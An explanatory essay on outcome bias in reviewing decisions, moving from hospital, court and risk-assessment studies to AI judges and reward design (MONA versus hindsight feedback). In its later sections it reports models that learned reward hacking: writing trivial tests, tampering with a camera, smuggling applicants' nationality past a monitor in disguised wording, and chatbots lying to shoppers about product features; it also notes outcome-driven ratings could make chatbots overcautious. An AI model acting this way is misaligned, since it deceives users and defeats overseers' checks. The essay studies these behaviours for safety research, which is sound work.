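The reviewer who lowered the estimate to 20% cited two facts that were already in the file and had not seemed decisive an hour earlier. The death also cannot account for so large a drop. Even if every patient who wrongly received the drug died, the probability that this decision was sound could fall no lower than about 31% (0.045 / 0.145).

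The other reviewer changed the verdict because of what the doctor had been told. The nurse's note would have counted against the decision just as much if the patient had survived. The hospital can test this by applying the rule that Dror and colleagues suggest for confident judgments, giving the original file and the note to another reviewer, who does not know that the patient died. If that reviewer also finds the decision unsound, the revision does not depend on the death. The first reviewer's attempted revision could not pass this test, because that reviewer had nothing new to add to the file.

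A new fact does not always justify changing the verdict. Suppose the woman was taking a blood thinner, but she was alone and unable to speak, and no record available to the doctor mentioned it. The treatment was more dangerous than anyone realized, and the hospital might decide to test future patients' blood before giving the treatment. But the decision was still sound given what the doctor could have known.

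Hospitals should also run the second stage when the patient survives. Otherwise they would discover ignored warnings only when a patient died, and a doctor who ignored the same warning but whose patient survived by luck would keep a clean record. The choice of which cases to investigate would then reintroduce outcome bias.

The final report should contain both verdicts, the reasons for each and any fact that explains the difference between them. With enough cases, the hospital can also measure how much weight its reviewers give to outcomes. In cases like this one, learning of a death should lower their estimate by about 21 percentage points before they search for anything else. If deaths lower it by more than twice that amount (42 points) on average, and good outcomes also raise it by more than twice the correct amount, the reviewers would be more accurate without knowing the outcome.

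The hospital must also state beforehand what each verdict is for, just as the FDA asks companies to name the main reading. This choice affects how doctors behave. If only a documented fact can change the locked verdict, a doctor who departs from standard treatment because of a well-founded hunch gets no credit when the patient recovers, and so has the same reason to avoid risk as under a fully blind review. The hospital could keep the strict rule for single cases but judge a doctor's overall record by many outcomes, as a bank can with its loan officers. A doctor whose unconventional decisions work out unusually often would then get credit for them.

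## Whether recording a first verdict protects the judgment

Before learning of the patient's death, the reviewer of the stroke case recorded that the treatment was probably sound. The lock keeps that verdict on record, but the death may still sway the reviewer's later judgment. Few experiments have tested whether a staged procedure improves that later judgment, though laboratories already use such procedures. According to *Biased and Biasing*, the FBI Laboratory put more emphasis on a linear approach at least partly because of the official findings on the Mayfield case.

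### Delaying facts in a criminal risk assessment

Oberlader and Verschuere (2025) ran the most direct test, in *Bias is persistent*. They asked 308 people, most with no experience of risk assessment, to judge how likely a man convicted of raping a colleague was to offend again. Participants watched a short video about a scale that predicts reoffending from age at release and criminal record, then scored the man on four of its six items. The researchers told everyone the correct result, a below-average risk with a 20% chance of any new offense within five years. Participants then said whether their own assessment would be equal to, above or below the scale's.

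The full case file also contained facts that the scale does not use but that made the man look dangerous, such as a lack of empathy for the victim. Among participants who never saw these facts, 48% departed from the scale, compared with 76% of those who read them before using the scale and 72% of those who read them after using it but before giving their own assessment. Nearly all the departures were upward.

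Seeing the extra facts at the start increased departures from the scale by 0.40 standard deviations (95% credible interval 0.14 to 0.68). Delaying the facts reduced departures by an estimated 0.08 standard deviations, in an analysis that assumed delay could not do harm. The data were about 7.5 times more likely if delay made no difference than if it helped. That ratio fell to 2.75 when the researchers excluded the quarter of participants who had scored the man incorrectly, so the evidence against a small benefit is only moderate.

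A verdict locked before participants saw the extra facts would presumably have resembled the verdicts of people who never saw them. Locking would therefore have kept a less biased judgment on record, even though delaying the facts did little to reduce bias in the final one. But before reading the extra facts, participants only answered the scale's questions and didn't write down their own opinion. They might have been less influenced by those facts if they had committed to an opinion and had to explain any change.

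Kukucka, who helped develop the expanded forensic method, and Quigley-McBride objected that the method would have excluded the irrelevant facts. Oberlader and Verschuere replied that this is rarely possible in risk assessment, because there is little guidance on what counts as relevant and German law requires experts to consider the individual case. The critics also pointed out that real experts, unlike the participants, don't learn the correct score. The researchers had provided it so that everyone would start from the same number, and knowing it should have made it easier to stick to the scale. Both sides agree that the experiment could not show how people's thinking changed along the way. The experiment also left other parts of the method untested, including the requirement to document each change of opinion.

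### Choosing what to hold back

Staging can do harm if the organizer withholds the wrong information. In *Re*, a letter about the expanded forensic method, Freeman and Strömmer (2021) discuss the autopsy of George Floyd, who died after a police officer knelt on his neck. The pathologist declined to watch the video of the restraint before the autopsy, to avoid bias. Dror and Kukucka had already used the case to show that withholding some information can impede an investigation. Freeman and Strömmer agree, arguing that an investigator of a sudden death in custody should always start from the circumstances. It would be better to hide the dead person's race from the investigator.

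They propose finding the biasing facts by imagining the case with those facts changed. Suppose a large black man had knelt on the neck of a slight, handcuffed white woman while a crowd begged him to stop. If an examiner would classify her death differently, the people's identities are influencing the conclusion. A hospital reviewer could similarly ask, "Would I have said this if the patient had survived?" But Fischhoff's students were poor at setting aside an outcome they knew, so it would be safer to give the altered case to another reviewer and compare the answers.

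Experts also disagree about which information is most biasing. When researchers asked 52 legal psychologists how they would assess a child's allegation of abuse, 19 chose to read the interview transcript, then watch the recording, then read the suspect's statement. Another 16 would watch the recording before reading the transcript. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* explains that some regarded the recording as the most accurate evidence, while others worried that the child's visible emotions would sway them.

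### Trials that decide liability first

Some civil trials have two stages. The jury first decides whether the defendant is liable, and hears evidence about the plaintiff's losses only if the answer is yes. In an ordinary trial, the jury hears everything together. Greene (2009), in *Psychological Issues in Civil Trials*, describes an experiment in which mock jurors used the severity of an injury when judging liability, although in theory severity matters only for damages.

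Telling people to disregard what they have heard is a weak alternative. Diamond and Salerno's *Empirical analysis of juries in tort cases* describes an experiment in which prejudicial evidence led both judges and jurors to find liability more often, even when the court had ruled it inadmissible.

Matt Groebe, writing in The Jury Expert, reports an experiment on whether splitting the trial works better. College students read about a town that had no bridge operator in winter. Some acted as council members deciding, before any flood, whether to require an operator, and 41% said yes. Others acted as jurors after a flood destroyed a bakery and its owner sued the town. Of the jurors who read the evidence about the damage, 95% found the town liable, compared with 54% of those who read only the evidence about liability.

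Groebe concludes that splitting the trial essentially eliminated hindsight bias, because the difference between 41% and 54% was not statistically significant. That conclusion is too strong, since the article gives no sample sizes and the council members answered a different question from the jurors. The three groups also gave similar estimates of the chance of a preventable flood, so hindsight bias may not have caused the difference between the two sets of jurors. Outcome bias explains that difference better, because the jurors who knew the full damage blamed the town more but did not think a flood was more likely.

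Jurors in a split trial still know that something went wrong, and they can imagine how bad it was. In a second experiment, Groebe had mock jurors read about either a minor flood or the devastating floods in Nashville, and then describe the most likely or the most severe damage to the bakery. None of them learned the actual damage. Among those who had imagined the most likely damage, 52% found the town liable, compared with 76% of those who had imagined the most severe damage. This is another reason for a hospital to include cases with good outcomes among those it sends to reviewers.

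Groebe cites two earlier studies in which defendants also won more often in split trials. But in *Compensating Plaintiffs and Punishing Defendants*, separating compensation from punishment unexpectedly raised the punitive awards set in the later stage. Mock jurors in that study had not misused the evidence about punishment when setting compensation, so there was no misuse for the separation to prevent. Diamond and Salerno also caution that nobody knows how closely simulated trials match real ones, especially when the jurors are students.

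Split trials probably protect the liability verdict because the jury does not reconsider it after hearing about the damage. In the risk study, participants gave their overall assessment after reading everything. A hospital that locks in a verdict on the process, but acts on a second judgment made after reviewers learn of the death, will probably get results more like those of the risk study.

### When the first verdict holds back the second

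A recorded verdict can also have too much influence. In a 1969 experiment described in *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, students acting as jurors gave a tentative verdict and later a final one. Those who first said "innocent" tended to acquit, and those who first said "guilty" were more likely to convict. This could be anchoring, where an earlier judgment pulls a later one toward it. But students who found the early evidence convincing may also have had good reason to keep their view.

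People don't always stick to their earlier judgments. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* describes fingerprint examiners who had previously declared a match. When given misleading information suggesting the match was an error, they tended to change their answer to "no match" or "cannot decide". Researchers could detect the change because they had the examiners' original decisions.

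Anchoring is usually less harmful than overreacting to an outcome. By the earlier formula for a judge's error, a reviewer who gives the outcome too little weight, or ignores it, is at least as accurate as one who never sees it, but a reviewer who overreacts enough is less accurate.

Anchoring does the most harm when the new evidence is strong. In the stroke case, the reviewer's confidence that the decision was sound should drop from 90% to about 69% on learning of the death, so stopping at 80% is a modest error. But the nurse's note that the doctor had heard about the blood thinner justified a drop to 5%. A reviewer who stopped at 50% would be judging a clearly unsound decision as equally likely to be sound or unsound.

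### AI judges that see an earlier score

Developers often use large language models to grade the work of other models. In multi-stage grading, a later judge's prompt may include an earlier score. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested how such scores affect eight models grading 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and gave an attempt number and a prior score. The prompt presented this score as genuine, but the researchers had drawn it at random from scores below 4, the threshold for acceptance.

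Across 185,271 valid evaluations, this information clearly lowered the average grades of seven models. The drop was 0.71 points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, 0.41 for GPT-4.1 and only 0.03 for Llama 3.3 70B. Claude's acceptance rate fell by 22 percentage points. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may respond differently.

The value of the prior score sometimes mattered little. On one piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1's average grade fell from 5.00 to 4.36 when the prompt included a prior score, and the drop was almost the same whether that score was 1.0 or 3.9. The model may have been responding to the news that an earlier version had failed rather than to the score itself. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because the prompt with the score also differed in other ways from the prompt that mentioned only a revision.

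A test on marketing messages is more directly relevant to the risk of locking in a mistaken verdict. GPT-4.1 rechecked 222 messages that another AI system had classified incorrectly. It corrected 21.6% of them when the prompt left out the earlier label and 11.3% when it included the label. On another 219 messages, a deliberately wrong label reduced accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%.

The researchers tried two remedies on GPT-4.1, a warning to disregard earlier scores and an instruction to analyze each criterion step by step before grading. On a single summary, the prior score lowered the grade by 0.43 points without a remedy, 0.46 with the warning and 0.63 with step-by-step analysis. The warning worked better on the 219 messages, where accuracy with the warning was 74.4% whether or not the wrong label was shown. On the 222 misclassified messages, showing the old label still cut corrections from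 29.7% to 22.5% with the warning. Kapetanovic and colleagues recommend leaving irrelevant earlier scores out of the prompt where possible.

### AI judges that can check the evidence

*Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI judges that can investigate for themselves rely less on someone else's verdict. Four judges that could run code, query databases and inspect files each decided whether another AI system had completed a task, and automatic checks supplied the right answer. The researchers then repeated the evaluation with a note saying that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite conclusion.

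When the judge's original verdict was right, the note was false, and the judge reversed up to 40% of these verdicts, depending on the judge and the set of tasks. In one case, the judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had moved correctly but still failed the work. In between 67% and 75% of the two Claude models' harmful reversals, the model likewise investigated much as before and reached the right conclusion, then gave the verdict in the note. Those two models also reversed correct verdicts more often when they investigated longer, so asking them to investigate more may not help.

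In tests on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a note claiming that a particular error was present had much more effect than one requesting a check for it. Someone running a second stage could therefore ask a judge to check for unlisted medication without reporting what the first judge concluded.

Brown and colleagues also tried four remedies on Sonnet 4.6. They measured how often the note overturned correct verdicts and how often it corrected wrong ones:

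| Remedy | Correct verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% |
| One-line instruction not to defer to earlier verdicts | 5% | 12% |
| Checklist requiring specific evidence | 16% | 19% |
| Guidance based on the judge's past runs | 8% | 13% |
| Second pass to audit "fail" verdicts | 16% | 29% |

The one-line instruction gives better results when the judge would be right more than about 58% of the time without the note. If the judge would be right in 80 of 100 cases, adding the note makes about 14 correct verdicts wrong and corrects six wrong ones, a net loss of about eight correct verdicts. The instruction reduces that loss to about two. If the judge would be right in only 50 cases, the note produces a net gain of six without the instruction and about four with it.

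This calculation applies to notes that always contradict the judge, as they did in the experiment. The researchers also knew what kind of note they were defending against, so the remedies may work less well elsewhere. About a third of the helpful corrections came from better investigation, and a good remedy would preserve those.

### Separate judges and fixed formulas

Using a different judge for the second stage prevents people from defending their own first verdict, but only if the new judge doesn't see that verdict. In the stroke case, the hospital should therefore hide both the first verdict and the death from the second reviewer, who checks the nurse's note. Two reviewers may disagree for reasons unrelated to the note, so important cases need several reviewers at each stage.

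When the outcome is the only new information, a formula can replace the second opinion. The first reviewer thought the decision was nine times as likely to be sound as unsound. Death from bleeding is a quarter as likely after a sound decision as after an unsound one, so the death lowers the odds to 9 × 0.25 = 2.25, or about a 69% probability that the decision was sound. Using the formula prevents a reviewer from overreacting to the death or clinging to the first verdict. Oberlader and Verschuere likewise suggest rules for when and how far assessors may depart from a risk scale, citing research in which experts' departures made predictions less accurate.

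A formula is only as accurate as the success and failure rates it uses, and it can't interpret an unexpected fact like the nurse's note. So it makes sense to use a formula to account for the outcome and fresh reviewers to assess new facts about the decision, though none of these experiments tested that combination.

### Scoring reviewers by their locked forecasts

A locked first verdict lets an organization measure how good its reviewers are, even if it doesn't improve their second verdict. For this, reviewers need to forecast something observable, such as whether a plan will succeed. The organization can't use a plan's success or failure to directly score a verdict that the decision was sound, because sound decisions sometimes fail.

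The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecasts and the results, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0. Lower scores are better. Suppose a reviewer gives ten unconventional plans a 0.3 chance each, and seven succeed. The score is

(7 × 0.7² + 3 × 0.3²) / 10 = 0.37.

A forecast of 0.7 for each plan would have scored

(7 × 0.3² + 3 × 0.7²) / 10 = 0.21.

If a plan's true chance of success is *p* and the reviewer forecasts *f*, the expected score is

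*p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)².

The first term comes from luck, and the second is the reviewer's error. Reviewers therefore get the best expected score by reporting what they believe, provided the organization will score the plan whatever they say. Because of hindsight bias, reviewers must record the forecast before they learn the outcome.

Scores are comparable only when reviewers judge similar plans. A reviewer who correctly gives every plan a 0.95 chance of success will score about 0.05 on average, while one who correctly gives every plan a 0.5 chance will score 0.25. The second reviewer scores worse only because those plans are harder to predict. Telling good plans from bad ones also improves the score. If 30% of plans succeed, forecasting 0.3 for all of them scores 0.21. A reviewer who correctly gives 40% of the plans a 0.6 chance and the rest a 0.1 chance scores 0.15.

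Ten plans can be enough to show that a forecast is badly wrong. If each plan had a 0.3 chance of success, seven or more would succeed only about 1% of the time. Smaller errors take many more plans to detect. An organization that wants an 80% chance of showing that a forecast of 0.3 is wrong, at the usual 5% significance level, needs about 13 plans if the true chance is 0.7, about 45 if it is 0.5 and about 170 if it is 0.4.

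Ranking reviewers can take even more cases. If one reviewer always says 0.5, another always says 0.6, and 0.6 is correct, an organization needs about 750 plans judged by both to have the same chance of showing that the second has the better score. All these figures assume that the plans succeed or fail independently. An organization may learn little more from ten plans that rely on the same untested technique than from one.

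### Plans that nobody tries

Suppose the organization goes ahead only with plans that reviewers give at least a 0.5 chance of success. It would reject all ten plans in the example and never learn that seven would have succeeded. It would find out when reviewers were too optimistic, because plans they overrated would go ahead and fail, but not when they were too pessimistic. So a reviewer who unfairly marked down unconventional plans could keep an excellent record.

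Reviewers could also reduce their penalties by forecasting dishonestly. Suppose a reviewer believes a plan has a 0.6 chance of success. If she forecasts 0.6, the plan goes ahead and adds an expected 0.24 to her total penalty, but if she forecasts 0.4, the plan is stopped and adds nothing. Scoring only the plans that go ahead can therefore encourage the same caution as outcome-blind review.

An organization can address both problems by trying a random tenth of the rejected plans and counting each of their scores ten times. A reviewer's expected total penalty is then the same as if the organization had tried every plan, so reviewers can't expect to reduce it by forecasting low to get a plan rejected. If reviewers gave 100 rejected plans a 30% chance of success each, and seven of a random ten succeeded, the best estimate would be that 70 of the 100 would have worked. The 95% confidence interval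 would be wide, from about 35% to 93%, but would still exclude the reviewers' 30%.

Trying rejected plans isn't always acceptable. A hospital cannot give patients a treatment that its reviewers think will harm them just to test the reviewers. It could limit random trials to cheap, reversible plans that reviewers only narrowly rejected, but the results might not apply to plans they rated much lower. Sometimes another organization supplies the missing outcome, as when one bank refuses a borrower who then gets a loan from another. But those borrowers aren't a random sample, because the second bank may have approved them for reasons the first bank missed.

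## Whether AI overseers should judge before or after seeing consequences

Developers train many AI systems by reinforcement learning, in which the system tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to repeat those with higher rewards. Some rewards come from an overseer, who may be a person or another AI model. Like a hospital reviewing its doctors, the overseer can rate an action by how sensible it looks or wait to see its results. The timing matters even more in training than in a review, because training repeatedly adjusts the system toward whatever the overseer rewards, including anything rewarded by mistake.

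Reward hacking is getting a high reward in a way the designers would not want if they understood it. Two papers propose ways to prevent it that differ in when overseers judge an action. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) recommends foresight approval, a reward based on how useful an action looks before anyone observes its consequences. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) recommends hindsight feedback, a rating given after the evaluator has seen real or simulated consequences.

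### How MONA limits what an agent plans for

MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent in state *s*ᵢ learns to choose the action *a*ᵢ that maximizes

*r*(*s*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ) + E[*γ* *r*(*s*ᵢ₊₁, *a*ᵢ₊₁) + *γ*² *r*(*s*ᵢ₊₂, *a*ᵢ₊₂) + …].

Here *r* is the reward for a step, and *γ* is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The expected later rewards make the agent plan. An action that earns no reward now is worth taking if it leads to high rewards later, whether by helping with the task or by making a later evaluator easier to fool.

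MONA removes the later rewards. The agent learns to maximize

*r*ᴵ(*s*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ) + *r*ᴬ(*s*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ),

where *r*ᴵ is the immediate reward and *r*ᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's prospects. The agent can still learn to act for the long term, but only in ways that the overseer can recognize in advance as useful. The overseer may put a lot of work into the estimate, for example by commissioning a research project, but must not base it on what the action actually led to.

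Suppose an agent first writes tests for a program and then writes the program. It can earn up to 1 for correct tests and up to 1 for a program that passes them. Easy tests and thorough tests both earn 0.9, but its program passes all the easy tests and only 60% of the thorough ones. If *γ* is 1, ordinary training gives the agent 1.9 for writing easy tests and 1.5 for writing thorough ones, so it learns to write easy tests. Under MONA, it earns 0.9 for writing either kind, so it has no reason to prefer either. If easy tests were correct slightly more often and earned 0.95, MONA would also teach the agent to write them.

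Farquhar and colleagues state the difference as a theorem about control incentives. An agent has a control incentive over a quantity if controlling it directly could help the agent do better by its own objective. When a MONA agent chooses *a*ᵢ, it has control incentives over the current state, reward and approval, but not over any later state or reward. An ordinary agent has them over every state and reward from step *i* to the end. The proof is short because later rewards do not appear in the MONA agent's objective.

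A MONA agent still has an incentive to control the overseer's current approval, so it can gain by persuading the overseer that a bad action will turn out well. Farquhar and colleagues call this single-step reward hacking, because one undesired action earns a high reward by itself. In multi-step reward hacking, the reward requires at least two steps. MONA is meant to prevent only the multi-step kind, and only by removing the incentive for it from training. A model that had acquired goals of its own might still pursue a long plan that training never rewarded.

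How designers divide a task into steps therefore matters, because a step long enough to contain an entire harmful plan gets no protection. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step no larger than overseers can evaluate accurately, and accept that this may severely constrain very capable systems.

### Three tests of MONA

To test MONA, the researchers built three small environments in which reward hacking would earn more reward. Ordinary training and MONA used the same rewards and differed only in whether later rewards counted toward earlier actions.

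In one environment, Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another AI model rated the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct tests that were trivial to pass. Its training reward was high, but its programs did badly on better tests that the researchers had withheld. MONA produced better programs despite a lower training reward. These results are averages over ten training runs of each kind. The researchers had prompted the model to act as a bad programmer so that it would have room to improve, and they think this affected what it learned.

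In the loan environment, the model rewrote an invented loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then approved or refused the loan from the rewritten version alone. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the "correct" decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. Ordinary training produced a model that scored higher than was possible without knowing the nationality, yet the monitor found almost nothing to penalize. The model had learned to pass the nationality on in disguise, and its score dropped sharply when the researchers changed the nationality and left the rest of the application alone. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without the nationality, and changing the nationality made no difference.

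A mistake in one experiment suggests that the monitor's penalty didn't teach the model to hide what it was doing. The researchers had reversed the sign of the penalty, so the model earned extra reward for mentioning nationality. It still didn't mention nationality openly and still passed it on in disguise. The researchers think the model already tended to avoid the subject before training. The reward for the final decision encouraged it to pass the information on, and its existing tendencies probably determined how.

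The third environment was a simple grid on which an agent had to push one block into a hole. A camera ended the task when it detected the block going in, so an agent could collect a second reward by first interfering with the camera. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to do this, but the MONA agent did not.

In the grid, the researchers also varied the quality of the approval by adding random noise to perfect approval, which they calculated from a policy they already knew to be good. With noisier approval, an agent had to count real rewards over more steps to complete the task. Even with a lot of noise, some planning horizon gave good performance without reward hacking, though not always MONA's one-step horizon. These results are encouraging about overseers who make random errors, but less informative about overseers who all make the same error or who have no good policy to start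 from.

### What happens when approval depends on outcomes

A developer might hope to improve foresight approval by checking it against results, and the researchers tried this in the loan environment. They had a frozen model, one that training did not change, decide on the loan from each rewritten application. They then used the score of that decision as the approval for the rewriting step.

The agent in this arrangement could not coordinate with its future self, but it still quickly learned to word its summaries so that the frozen model's decisions depended on nationality. Having the agent look only one step ahead did not prevent this reward hacking, because the approval for that step now included the flawed outcome score.

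This result also suggests that the trick in the earlier loan experiment may have needed only one step, since an agent can exploit a model that never adapts to it. Farquhar and colleagues checked, and found that with ordinary training the agent first learned a trick that needed little coordination between the two steps, and later a better one that did need coordination.

They arrange the possible sources of approval roughly from safest to least safe, according to how much each depends on outcomes:

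1. The overseer imagines finishing the task personally and approves actions that would help.
2. The overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on, without seeing what the agent does next.
3. The overseer relies on a better predictor, such as a prediction market or a research team.
4. The overseer finishes the task in a simulator, or in reality, and uses the resulting reward.
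5. The agent finishes the task in a simulator.
6. The agent finishes the task in reality, which makes the method equivalent to ordinary reinforcement learning.

Farquhar and colleagues expect that overseers will often be right to predict an action's usefulness without seeing its consequences, and they used this kind of approval in their main experiments. Overseers could instead judge an action by imagining how they would finish the task themselves, which is safer but rules out any plan they could not carry out.

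A prediction market can reproduce the flaw in an outcome score even when nobody observes an outcome. Traders who noticed the disguised nationality in a loan summary would correctly predict a high score. The overseer would see only their confident forecast and reward the trick. The overseer's choice of question therefore matters, because when the score is flawed, asking whether something will score well can give a different answer from asking whether it is a good way to do the job.

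### Move 37

In the second game of its match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, the computer program AlphaGo played a move (move 37) that top players thought was a blunder. After the game they understood that it was brilliant. If expert overseers had trained AlphaGo by rating how good each move looked, they would have rated this one poorly, and the program would have learned not to play it.

Farquhar and colleagues use this example to explain the main drawback of their method. MONA agents won't learn harmful strategies that people cannot understand, but they "will also not learn incomprehensible strategies that happen to be very good". A move like Move 37 would be "difficult, if not impossible" for them. The effect resembles conformism among human experts, but it occurs because the agent never earns a reward for the unconventional choice, not because it has a reputation to protect.

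Go is an unusually favorable case for judging by results. The designers wanted AlphaGo to win, and the rules determine exactly who has won, so a baffling strategy that wins is a good strategy. In most other work, the score only approximates what the designers want. A baffling strategy that scores well may be a discovery or may exploit a scoring error, and overseers can't always tell which. The example therefore shows how much performance can be lost under MONA, but not how often that much would be lost outside games.

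Designers can reduce this drawback in several ways, but each gives up some protection. The agent could explain its reasons before the overseer rates the action, which might have won approval for Move 37, but a persuasive explanation can also win approval for a bad action. Designers could also count real rewards for the next few steps and use approval only for later ones. On the grid, counting real rewards over more steps tended to improve performance but also made the agent interfere with the camera more often.

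In 2025 Farquhar and colleagues advised better monitoring first and did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time, because they thought developers could still detect and correct reward hacking before it did catastrophic harm. They made an exception for cases where even rare, disguised violations of a safety rule would be intolerable and the monitor might miss some. They warned that training against a weak monitor selects for violations it can't detect, much as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria.

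### How RLHS uses simulated consequences

Many developers train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare or rate responses and the chatbot learns to produce the kind they prefer. Liang and colleagues focus on ratings that users give at the end of a conversation. These ratings depend on how well the user expects things to go, which the chatbot has just influenced.

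They define two ways of valuing a conversation. Let *s* be the state of the world when the conversation ends and *z* the user's state of mind. Let *EU*(*s*, *z*) be the expected value to the user of everything that follows, according to the user's own preferences. It depends on *z* because the user's state of mind determines what the user does next. The foresight value is

E[*EU*(*s*, *z*)], with *s* drawn from the user's beliefs, *b*(*s* | *z*).

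The hindsight value is

E[*EU*(*s*, *z*)], with *s* drawn from an AI world model, *P*(*s* | *w*),

where *w* is the world model's own internal state. A chatbot can raise the foresight value by making the user believe something pleasant and false. It can't raise the hindsight value just by doing that, provided the world model never sees the conversation. The user's beliefs still affect the hindsight value, but only through what they lead the user to do.

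In the shopping version of the experiment, the user's true utility is 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that lacks a required feature. For a suitable product, it is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price the user paid. Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution, and none of the three on sale has it. The chatbot claims that one does, and the customer is 90% sure this is true. If that television would be the cheapest suitable one, the foresight value of buying it is

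0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8.

The hindsight value is −1. If the chatbot tells the truth, the customer buys nothing and both values are 0. Training on foresight value therefore rewards the lie, and training on hindsight value punishes it. A chatbot that Liang and colleagues trained on immediate ratings falsely claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution, while one trained with simulated consequences correctly said that none did.

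The researchers trained small chatbots based on Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B to advise shoppers, people choosing restaurants and students choosing courses. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the user, simulated the consequences and supplied the ratings. When the Llama-2 shopping chatbot learned from immediate ratings, its satisfaction ratings rose during training while the user's true utility fell below zero, but both rose when it learned from ratings given after simulated consequences. The simulation helped even when it revealed only some of the consequences.

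The benefit carried over to other subjects. The hallucination tests in the TrustLLM benchmark check how often a model makes things up, and higher scores are better. Llama-3-8B averaged 0.44 before this training, 0.43 after training on immediate shopping ratings, and 0.50 after training on hindsight ratings.

### A study with 200 shoppers

Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of the Llama-3-8B shopping chatbot, one trained on immediate ratings and one on hindsight ratings, on 200 people recruited online. Each person received a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and a list of products whose features were hidden. Half read answers from each version. They decided whether to buy and rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the chatbot again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product. The researchers used that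 choice to measure regret.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

Before the outcome, users rated the two chatbots almost the same. The gap was 0.05, which chance could easily produce with about 100 people in each group and a standard deviation of about 1. Yet one chatbot left its users worse off, on average, than if they had bought nothing, and their first ratings had no significant correlation with true utility. If these users had evaluated the chatbots without seeing outcomes, they would have missed this difference.

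The outcome was so informative because it revealed actor information. The chatbot had a table of every product's features that the shoppers could not see. A shopper who learned that the television lacked 8K resolution therefore had evidence of what information the chatbot had when it gave its advice. Similarly, a supervisor can learn from the patient's fall what the nurse could see.

Buyers learned only whether the product met the requirement, not whether it broke down a month later, so luck played no comparable part. If a chatbot honestly recommends a reliable television that happens to fail, an evaluator with outcome bias may rate the advice too low. Sampling many simulated outcomes for the same advice would average out the luck, but it would not correct an evaluator's tendency to react more strongly to failures than to successes. Training on such ratings could make a chatbot overcautious,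 just as harsh penalties for visible failure discourage experts from recommending anything risky.

### How both proposals can be right

Farquhar and colleagues respond directly to RLHS, which they describe as a remedy for sycophancy, a single-step reward hack in which a chatbot tells users what they want to hear. They are concerned with multi-step reward hacking, and they cite the loan experiment with the frozen model as a concrete case where hindsight feedback failed. For future systems more capable than people, they think it would be safer to keep foresight feedback and deal with misleading answers in other ways, such as scalable oversight, a family of methods for helping people judge work they could not judge unaided.

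The loan experiment only partly supports this reply. Its outcome score was wrong by design, since it rewarded decisions that depended on nationality. The shopping study's score was close to right, since a customer who needs 8K resolution is better off with a television that has it. So neither study shows that hindsight feedback fails when the outcome measure is sound, or that it is safe when the measure is flawed.

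Simulated consequences can also mislead. Liang and colleagues argue that errors in the world model do little harm because the chatbot's answers can't affect them. This does prevent the chatbot from influencing the simulator's predictions, but training can still reinforce answers that benefit from the simulator's fixed errors. If the simulator wrongly predicts that every expensive television has 8K resolution, a chatbot that steers customers toward expensive televisions will get good hindsight ratings. The agent in the loan experiment exploited the frozen model in much the same way.

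A longer task can contain both kinds of harm. Suppose a shopping assistant recommends a television and, a week later, writes a questionnaire asking the customer how well the television is working. The customer's answers determine the assistant's reward. If the assistant lied about the resolution, the answers will expose the lie only if the questionnaire asks about resolution, and ordinary training gives the assistant a reason to leave that question out.

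Under MONA, an overseer rates the questionnaire by how informative it looks, before any answers come back, so the assistant gains nothing by making it easy. But the overseer also rates the recommendation before anyone switches on the television, and so may fully approve the original lie. A simulation in which the assistant plays no part would expose the lie without relying on the questionnaire, as long as the simulator had accurate information about the television's resolution.

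Hindsight feedback is therefore most useful when a single answer can mislead the evaluator and someone other than the AI system can find out what happened. Foresight approval is most useful when the system acts over many steps and can influence what the evaluator later sees. The shopping study closely fits the first case, because the chatbot had no further role once the customer had decided. A developer whose system works alone for days on a customer's computer has to worry about both misleading answers and the system's influence on what the evaluator later sees.

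### How well overseers can judge plans in advance

Foresight approval requires an overseer who can tell a good plan from a bad one before anyone tries it, which is especially hard in research. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well AI models could do this by checking whether they preferred the same AI safety research proposals as experienced researchers did.

Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 research questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. Four of them scored each proposal separately, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. They had about six minutes per proposal for the first scores and four for discussion. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which a researcher was strongly confident about both and scored them at least two points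 apart.

Other researchers, who had not discussed the proposals with that person, preferred the same proposal an estimated 77% of the time. The best AI model, Anthropic's Fable 5, preferred it 60% of the time, and the lowest-scoring model about 41%. Random guessing would give 50%.

Even Fable 5's score is weak evidence of skill. A model guessing at random on 92 pairs would usually score between 40% and 60%, and the best of 19 models guessing independently, the number tested, would be expected to score about 60%. But Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% when it was allowed more reasoning, which is harder to explain by random guessing. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although Baig and colleagues count both among the leaders on general tests of AI agents, so greater general ability evidently had not brought better judgment of these proposals.

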